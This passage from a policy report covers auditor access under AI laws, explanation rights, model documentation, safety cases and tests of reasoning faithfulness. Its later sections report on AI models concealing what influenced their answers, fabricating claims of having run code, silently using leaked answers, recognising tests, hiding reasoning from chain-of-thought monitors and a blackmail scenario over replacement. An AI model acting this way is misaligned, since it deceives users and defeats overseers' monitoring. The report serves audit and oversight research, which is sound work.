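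For now, on-site review and remote access are the practical choices for an auditor looking for unknown problems, because she needs to be able to change what she examines when she finds something odd. Enclaves and proofs are better suited to checking a fixed claim repeatedly, such as whether the model on sale is still the one she tested.

#### When the developer refuses

None of these methods helps if the developer refuses. An auditor can then make her best guess or assume the worst. According to Buck, guessing lets a company benefit from hiding bad information, while assuming the worst may lead people inside the company to dismiss her verdict as uninformed. This happened when the website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some staff at Google DeepMind said the rating made the site less credible.

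Brundage and colleagues support drawing an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, along with a fair process for settling disagreements. An auditor can avoid much of Buck's problem by reporting exactly what she could not check and declining to approve it. Readers would then know that the safeguard was unverified, and she would not have to claim that it was bad.

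### What the laws say about access

The table compares the access clauses in the Illinois law, the U.S. House bill and the European Commission regulation.

| Law or bill | What the examiner may see | Limits on access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315, yearly auditor | "All materials reasonably necessary" | The developer may require on-premise review and restrict notes and copies |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | Necessary "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information | Similar to Illinois |
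| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The same categories, with materials unredacted | Security rules must be narrowly tailored, and the verifier must report any material limit |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755, Commission | Weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state | No limitation may materially impede an adequate evaluation |

In Illinois, an auditor who doubts a test score could argue that she needs to rerun the test, but a developer could answer that a working model is not a "material". The auditor would have a much easier time winning this argument under the FRONTIER Act because of the word "systems". Neither text's provisions on auditor access expressly mention weights, training data or retraining. But a separate 2025 bill in Congress would require developers of models above the 10^26 threshold to give the government code, training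 data, weights and details of the model's design on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators get "appropriate" access, which could mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each of which gives evaluators more information than the last. They suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. This reading is sensible but does not bind developers, so an evaluator who wants to retrain a model still has to negotiate for permission.

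## What developers can be required to explain

Legislators who call for "explainable" AI often don't specify whether they want an explanation of a decision about a person, of a model as a product, or of the developer's judgement that a model is safe enough to release. An auditor could spend a year studying a model's weights and training data and still be unable to tell a loan applicant why the bank rejected her.

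| What the company explains | To whom | Main duty in the EU | How someone could prove a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A decision about a person | That person | Data protection law and Article 86 of the AI Act | Change the facts named in the explanation and see whether the decision changes |
| A model as a product | Regulators, businesses that build on it, and the public | Article 53 of the AI Act | Compare the documents with the training records |
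| A judgement that a model is safe to release | The AI Office | The Model Report in the Code of Practice | Find false evidence, a missing step or a broken assumption |

### Decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the clearest right to an explanation. Article 22 covers decisions, such as refusing a loan, that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result. Under Article 15(1)(h) she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this entitled her to an explanation of her own case.

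The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled on this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score. But the score suggested that her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

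The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company also could not use the system's complexity as an excuse.

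The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A bank might write, "If your monthly debt payments had been €200 lower, we would have approved the loan." This kind of explanation is especially useful for foundation models, because anyone who can run the system can change one fact and see whether the result changes.

The applicant will find it harder to check what she is told. A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose its formula, the value it gave each of her details, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not require all of this. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This is better than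 the arrangement in Illinois, where the developer itself redacts the audit report.

An Austrian court ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, but the CJEU did not settle what the company had to tell her until more than five years later.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including lending and hiring, but not to critical infrastructure. The decision only has to be based on the system's output, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee make the final choice. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

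The start date of the right in Article 86 is hard to pin down. An Austrian government manual, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave it as 2 August 2026. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August.

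However, the rule that classifies Annex III uses as high-risk has been postponed until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Her argument is reasonable, but in the meantime the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim if the decision was fully automated.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the CJEU's reasoning should also govern Article 86. BEUC wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain. It also wants explanations to help people notice breaches of the AI Act, such as poor data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator.

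The deadline would be useful, since Article 86 has none. The last proposal would require too much of a letter to a loan applicant, who can tell whether the bank got her income wrong but not whether someone validated the training data properly. An auditor or inspector could check the validation better, and could start from a pattern in many applicants' complaints.

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for deployers, the businesses that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. A provider whose system lacks this ability might therefore omit that item, though the general duty would remain. The Future of Privacy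 Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

### When a bank builds on someone else's model

Suppose a bank builds its own loan-screening tool on a model from Larkfield. The bank decides why and how to use the applicant's data, so it owes her the explanation under the GDPR. It also owes her any explanation required by Article 86, because it is the deployer. Since it built the tool for its own use, it will also be the provider under Article 13. Larkfield owes the applicant nothing under these three provisions, even if the tool's assessment of her came mostly from its model.

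This would change if Larkfield sold a finished credit score. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Larkfield could then owe the applicant an explanation directly. If Larkfield sold a finished hiring tool, it would be the provider under Article 13. The AI Office would normally supervise both the tool and the model, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

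Ordinarily, the bank has to explain a system without being able to see inside its most important part. Larkfield must give it the facts listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, such as the model's intended tasks, its size and the origin of its training data. None of these would do much to explain a particular refusal. But Larkfield must also provide enough information for the bank to meet its own duties under the Act. Developers that sign the Code normally have 14 days to answer a request for necessary extra information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. The bank could use such a request to ask, for example, whether Larkfield had tested how often changing an applicant's name altered the model's assessment.

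South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers developers more directly, because it applies both to companies that develop AI and to those that offer products or services using it. A company that provides "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loans and job applicants, must prepare and carry out a plan to explain the AI's final result and the main criteria behind it, and to give an overview of the training data. A developer that offers only a general-purpose model may not have this duty until someone uses the model for a high-impact purpose.

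The Korean duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, so the obvious defence for developers of neural networks is that they cannot feasibly explain an output. A regulator could answer that rerunning the system with one fact changed is nearly always feasible. The penalty is also weak. A company that fails to explain can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the failure, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

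### Documenting a model

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer itself to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give businesses a shorter set of facts, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases its weights and certain other information under a free and open-source licence must still publish the summary, but is exempt from the first two duties unless its model poses systemic risk.

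The documentation for regulators has to include reasons as well as facts. Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. The Code of Practice turns these requirements into the *Model Documentation Form*. Its recommended lengths range from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process, and add up to about 3,000 words. Larkfield could fill in some of the fields well or badly:

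| Field | Entry that would satisfy the form | Entry that would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing used for training | "2.0 × 10^26 operations", with the method of measurement | "About 10^26 operations", which is precise enough for national authorities but not for the AI Office |
| Reasons for design choices | "We removed detailed virology papers because, in early tests, training the model to refuse had not worked." | "We made every choice with quality and safety in mind." |
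| How the company obtained its data | Its rules for selecting web pages, its methods for making synthetic data, and how it acquired rights to data from others | "Public and licensed sources" |
| Methods for addressing bias in the data | "None", if that is true | A link to the company's ethical principles |

The last row shows the limit of a duty to document. Developers must describe their methods "if any", so a developer that did nothing about bias can comply by truthfully answering "none". That answer would still help a regulator decide where to look.

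Some entries also provide a check on others. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (essentially, each weight) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Suppose Larkfield reports 1.1 × 10^12 parameters and 3.0 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives about 2.0 × 10^26 operations, which matches the first row of the table. If Larkfield had entered 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the AI Office would see a figure 22 times too small. There could be an innocent reason, since some models use only part of their parameters for each token. The AI Office could ask for the training logs to find out.

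The form has no field for the results of the model's evaluation, although Article 53 requires the documentation to include them. The Code deals with evaluation results in its safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. A regulator who wants to know how any other model performed would have to ask for more than the completed form.

The public summary of training data follows a separate template, which the AI Office published in July 2025. Larkfield would have to name the large public datasets it used, say when its software collected web pages, and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. A general description such as "text from the open web" would not be enough. A newspaper could use the list to see whether Larkfield had taken a great deal from its site, but the template does not require a list of individual works, so a novelist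 could not find out whether the model was trained on her book.

### Justifying a release

An official who had read all this would know how Larkfield made its model but not why the company thought it safe to sell. The Code's safety chapter fills the gap for models with systemic risk. The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time of release, that includes:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
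- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

This goes further than the transparency reports in California and New York, which need only summarise a developer's risk assessments and their results.

Larkfield could not justify releasing its hospital-hacking model just by reporting that the score of 38 was below its own limit of 50. It would do better to show that the simulated hospital network was easier to enter than nearly all real ones, and to explain how much room it had left for error. It might add that its reasoning would fail if a new hacking tool raised the score above 50. This statement is particularly useful to the AI Office, which can later test the model with new tools without repeating the whole assessment.

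The AI Office could prove that a developer had failed to comply if the report left out a required part, relied on a false result or was not updated after one of its own conditions for an update had been met. A complete and honest but unconvincing argument is much harder to challenge, because officials would have to show that the risk was unacceptable.

#### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Britain's Ministry of Defence also uses them, and its guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, covers developing a case through a system's life cycle and adding and removing caveats.

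The author of a safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. Larkfield's main claim might be that selling the model to everyone will not make successful attacks on hospitals materially more likely. It could rest on four others:

1. The simulated network is easier to enter than nearly all real hospital networks. Larkfield offers a comparison with 60 hospitals as evidence.
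2. The tests brought out the model's full hacking ability. Retraining it and giving it better tools raised the score only from 38 to 41.
3. Filters stop most attackers. Skilled testers needed 200 hours to get one attack past them.
4. Staff would notice the remaining attackers in time. In drills, they closed the accounts before the attacks succeeded.

A critic can now dispute a particular claim. She might accept the first three but point out that the staff knew when the drills would take place.

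Laying out the argument also shows how small doubts about each claim combine into a larger doubt about the whole. If each of the four claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the claims are independent, and Larkfield needs all of them, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. An assessor who found every step convincing should still expect the argument to fail about one time in five. Larkfield could improve the odds by adding safeguards that work even if one of the claims is false.

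In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Because its model scored 38, Larkfield can hardly use the first argument and has to rely heavily on its controls. It would need new evidence for its safety case whenever it loosened a filter.

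Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could easily make the same mistake. The law should therefore require developers to give their safety case to an outside critic before release, and to include the critic's reply in their submission to the regulator.

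### Rewriting a vague clause

Consider a bill with the words "the model shall be explainable". A company could claim to comply by publishing an article about neural networks, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. A drafter can make the clause testable in six steps:

1. **Object.** She chooses what the company must explain. Here it is each refusal of a consumer loan in which a model's output affected the result. The developer's decision to release the model would need a separate clause.
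2. **Audience.** The explanation is for the applicant, so it has to make sense to someone with no technical training.
3. **Form.** The lender must write no more than 200 words, name the data it used, and state the smallest realistic change that would have led to approval. Without "smallest realistic", it could tell everyone that an extra €1 million would have helped.
4. **Test.** The regulator picks 200 explanations at random. It runs each application through the same version of the system 20 times unchanged and 20 times with only the stated change. The repetition is necessary because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.
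5. **Threshold.** An explanation holds if the system refuses the unchanged application at least 18 times and approves the changed one at least 18 times. The lender passes if at least 190 of the 200 explanations hold.
6. **Consequence.** A lender that fails must reconsider its refusals and stop using the system until it passes.

The sample is large enough that a lender whose explanations hold 98 per cent of the time would pass more than 99 tests in 100, while one whose explanations hold only 90 per cent of the time would pass fewer than one in 100. The regulator would need 8,000 runs, which is a small job for a system that screens loans, and would not need to see the model's weights.

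The finished clause might read:

> If a lender refuses a consumer loan and a model's output affected the result, the lender shall tell the applicant within 14 days which of her data it used and the smallest realistic change to them that would have led to approval. This explanation shall be in plain words and no longer than 200 words. Each year the regulator shall test 200 such explanations by the method in Schedule 1. If fewer than 190 pass, the lender shall reconsider every refusal since its last successful test and shall stop using the system until it passes. The model's developer shall keep every version that the lender used available for testing for two years.

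The last sentence imposes a duty that only Larkfield can perform. Developers regularly withdraw old models, and without the original version nobody could repeat the decision.

A lender could pass this test by truthfully telling an applicant that lower debts would have got her the loan, while hiding that a different postcode would have done so too. The regulator should therefore also change details that the explanation leaves out, such as the applicant's name and address, and see whether the decision changes.

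## Testing whether an explanation is true

A regulator can check a bank's explanation of an automated decision by changing the fact that the explanation names and running the system again. The reasons a foundation model writes for its own answers are harder to check. The model produces them as it produces any other text, one word after another, and nothing in that process ensures that they match what led to the answer.

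In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple case of a model wrongly explaining how it reached an answer. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and traced the computation inside the model. One path estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a valid method but not the one it had used. It had probably learned that description from lessons in its training data, but it had learned to add in another way.

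### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the explanation names a factor known to have changed the answer. Testers rarely know what changed an answer, so they plant a cause themselves:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a randomly chosen letter.
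3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions, the hint changes 200 answers, and the stated reasoning mentions it in 80 of them. Faithfulness is 80 ÷ 200, or 40 per cent. The margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

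so the true rate probably lies between 33 and 47 per cent. This does not mean that 60 per cent of everything the model says about itself is false. The test covers only answers that this kind of hint changed.

Some of those switches may also be due to chance, since answers vary between runs. If the answers to 20 of the 1,000 questions would have switched to the hinted option without any hint, the tester should divide the 80 mentions by about 180 answers, which gives 44 per cent.

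*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option D and find a sound argument for it, which would then be part of the real cause of its answer. The objection is much weaker when the hint points to a wrong answer, since there is seldom a sound argument for one.

### What planted hints have revealed

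Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how the researchers added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard academic tests. The hints included a user's suggestion, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in metadata and information that the model should not have had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of candour. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

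Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did, which suggests that developers have some control over faithfulness.

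Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A loan applicant would normally see only the final answer, so an auditor who can read the full reasoning may find influences that the applicant never learns about.

### What a legal threshold would mean

Suppose a law required explanations to be 90 per cent faithful, and a regulator tested a model on 200 changed answers. To have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a model whose true rate was only 90 per cent, the regulator would have to require at least 188 explanations, or 94 per cent, to mention what changed the answer. A larger sample would easily narrow the gap between the pass mark and the legal standard.

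Scores depend on the choice of test. When Young applied three automated scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The choice of hints can matter even more. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A developer free to choose its own mix of hints could report almost any score. A law with a pass mark would therefore have to specify the questions, the hints and the scoring method.

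The more exactly the law describes the test, the easier it is to train a model to pass it. Larkfield could train its model to write "the professor's view influenced me" whenever a prompt mentioned a professor. The model would score 100 per cent, but its explanations could still omit the effect of an applicant's postcode. A regulator could make this harder by keeping the hints secret and changing them every year. It should also count explanations that falsely cite a hint as an influence.

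Training a model to explain itself better can be legitimate. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training reasoning to be more informative to an outside reader worked across several settings and also improved faithfulness. It is unclear how well these gains survive further training, which may reduce faithfulness substantially. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments in which rewarding models only for correct answers cut faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy, so a developer that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the decline.

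### Written reasoning as evidence

Most frontier models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other AI models to search this text for signs of misconduct. The hint tests suggest that this practice is unwise, but they mostly use questions that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

Harder tasks, however, may require a model to write out some of its reasoning, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Its 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which compute each word in a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an earlier one only if the model writes a word and then reads it, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. People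 can usually follow that text because models learn from human writing.

This is a good reason to expect, though not a guarantee, that a model planning an elaborate cyberattack would leave some of the plan in writing. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the incriminating part might be short enough for the model to work out without writing it down, and that some serious harms may need little reasoning. They also warn that developers could destroy the evidence by accident. If a company penalises suspicious words in the reasoning, the model may stop using those words but continue the behaviour. A company could also adopt a design that lets the model reason at length without writing.

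OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most worrying measurements so far. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and judge, for example, whether a planted change had influenced the answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers in that set mentioned the change more often than Sol's had, the reverse of the pattern Young found. An auditor should therefore check both the reasoning and the final answer.

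Planted hints also detect only one way in which reasoning can mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three, each with its own test:

| What is wrong with the reasoning | What the tester does | Sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model settled on the answer and then made up reasons | Plants a hint | The answer changes, but the reasoning does not mention the hint |
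| Writing helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Deletes steps or inserts mistakes | The answer stays the same when it should change |
| The choice of words carries a hidden code | Rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning | The model does worse on the task |

### Feature attribution

Other methods do not rely on the model's own account. Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest version removes one part at a time and measures the change in the output. If a loan model predicts a 70 per cent chance of refusal, and this falls to 30 per cent without the applicant's debts but only to 65 per cent without her job, the debts contributed 40 percentage points and the job five.

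In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues showed that an attribution method can help people recognize a bad model. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Ten of the 27 students who saw its predictions trusted it, but only three did after the attribution method highlighted the snow.

Testing an explanation by removing an input fails easily when another input carries the same information. If a bank's system has both an applicant's postcode and her street, removing either may change nothing, even though the decision depended on them. Some explanation methods hardly depend on the model at all. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that some popular methods still highlighted much the same parts of an image.

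A developer could also deliberately defeat attribution. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that decided by race, except on the artificial inputs that two common attribution methods generate. The methods often attributed its decisions to harmless factors instead. Attribution is also harder for a foundation model, because a reply of several hundred words has no single score to divide among the inputs.

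### Sparse autoencoders

For each word it processes, a model produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, which mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents these numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, then tries to reconstruct the original numbers from those features. Researchers name each feature based on the texts that activate it. The method is appealing because it can find concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

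In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. A linear probe is trained on examples that people have labelled, and it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

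Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The autoencoders at first seemed good at finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. The two studies are not fully independent, because two researchers worked on both.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the dictionaries themselves on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. An auditor who judged these dictionaries by reconstruction alone would have greatly overestimated how many true features they had found.

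The Google DeepMind result is strong evidence against using current autoencoders to detect something people can already define and label. It is weaker evidence against using them for discovery, because a linear probe cannot identify a problem nobody has labelled. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly concludes that it is reasonable to pursue more ambitious autoencoders, but not to think the current ones are great.

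### Circuit tracing

A list of active features does not show which of them produced the answer. Circuit tracing estimates how features affect one another and the output for a single response, and shows these estimates in an "attribution graph".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used an attribution graph to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Testers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph indicated that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator, and that a feature for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92". The graph's explanation is better than the model's because the user would want to know that the model had ignored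 its tool.

The graph can contain only what the feature dictionary captures, so a poor dictionary leaves gaps. Each graph covers one response, and experts have to interpret it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves". Lindsey's team said in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

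### Training a model to describe its own activity

The newest methods describe a model's internal activity in words. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, but they have no guarantee that it is right when they don't know the answer.

A natural language autoencoder does not need known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in ordinary language, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that these must contain real information about the activation. The versions the team evaluated reproduced 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

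Its most convincing success was helping to explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian, even before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They could confirm the explanation because the faulty data existed.

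The researchers also tested a description of the model's activations by editing it. The model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", as described. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the edited text back into activations and put those into the model. The model stopped using "rabbit" in about half of the attempts, usually ending on "mouse" or "house" instead. The description had therefore captured part, but not all, of the cause.

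The main weakness of the descriptions is that they often contain false statements about the model's input text, and training did not reduce the rate. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. But researchers worked out these rules from claims they could check against the text, so nobody knows how well they apply to claims about what the model intends.

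Stanley argues in *Anthropic's Activation Oracles* that when a tool produces language, people easily treat the output as an explanation even if it is better suited to auditing. An auditor can use a doubtful description as a lead and look for other evidence, but a loan applicant would have no way to check it.

### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, shows how a developer uses these methods before release. An AI investigator with a natural language autoencoder looked for differences between the model's internal activity and what the model had written in transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged. Another step grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

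In one transcript, the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had no means of running them. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activity included the words "never actually ran it". An auditor could confirm the fabrication from the transcript alone, but the descriptions added evidence that it was not an honest mistake. In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model had recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic concluded that none of the findings indicated a significant misalignment problem.

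The evidence for that conclusion is limited. All the activations came from an early version of the model, not the one on sale. The investigator also looked mainly at flagged transcripts, so the findings do not measure how common these behaviours are.

The card also has a score for "unfaithful thinking", which was slightly higher than for Claude Opus 5 but lower than for Mythos 5. It covers reasoning that would surprise someone in an important way if they had read only the model's output. This is useful, but it compares the reasoning with the output and not with the real cause of an answer, so a model that gave the same false reason in both would do well.

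A behavioural test in the card is more like the planted hints. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks with the solution left in the files. The model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. The sample was small, but an outsider could easily build a larger one.

| Published result | What an auditor would need to repeat it |
| --- | --- |
| Silent use of leaked answers | An ordinary account and coding tasks with planted solutions |
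| How much Astra's reasoning reveals | The full reasoning, a model to read it and a set of planted changes |
| Descriptions of Mythos 5.1's internal activity | The model's activations, a natural language autoencoder trained for it and the transcripts |

Auditors can practise the last method on other models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models. An auditor could then measure how often the descriptions are wrong before relying on them for a commercial model.

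Full reasoning is harder to obtain because developers worry that competitors could train on it and that it may contain dangerous information. Some still shared it with METR, on agreed terms, for a trial assessment in early 2026. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclose only part of what an outsider needs to judge faithfulness, and none reports a full set of tests. The companies also define their measures differently, so their scores cannot be compared.

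### Should the law require evidence from inside the model?

Advocates of a requirement argue that a company should not release a model whose reasoning it cannot check. So far, the more detailed proposals concern written reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to report faithfulness and four other indicators with each major release, and to give qualified outsiders the full reasoning and relevant details of the model's design. They describe a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan that would require a developer moving away from readable reasoning to show that its model had not become harder to monitor. Regulation could help preserve readable designs. Astra is a good argument for going beyond voluntary disclosure, because OpenAI openly reported the decline and drew heavy criticism but still released the model.

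Opponents of such a requirement can reply that regulators should test behaviour, because that is what harms people. This is right for many legal duties to explain, such as the bank's. The leaked-answer test also relied on behaviour alone to expose concealment.

Behavioural tests are much weaker evidence when a model may recognise that it is being tested. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's description of the model's internal activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot observe directly whether the model had recognised the test. Across many scenarios, however, such descriptions became less common when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic, as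 would be expected if the descriptions reflected something real.

Another objection is that a mandate would write immature methods into law. The history of sparse autoencoders supports this objection. If a legislature had required them in 2024, when they were the most fashionable method in the field, developers might still be using them to produce reports, even though a probe that takes little compute outperformed them a year later. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern that a firm commitment to preserve models' written reasoning in its present form could rule out training that makes models safer.

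The evidence supports giving auditors access to a model's internals, because methods that use this access have uncovered real faults that researchers could then confirm by other means. It does not support setting a pass mark for any of these methods, since their error rates on the most important questions are unknown. A legislature could avoid naming a method by tying the duty to the developer's own claims. Suppose Larkfield says it can safely sell its hacking model because a monitor reads the model's reasoning and catches attackers. Larkfield would then have to measure how often the released version's reasoning leaves out what the model is doing, publish the method and the margin of error, and let an auditor repeat the test with her own hints. If Larkfield relied on filters instead, it would have to prove that they work.

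## Who chooses and pays the auditor

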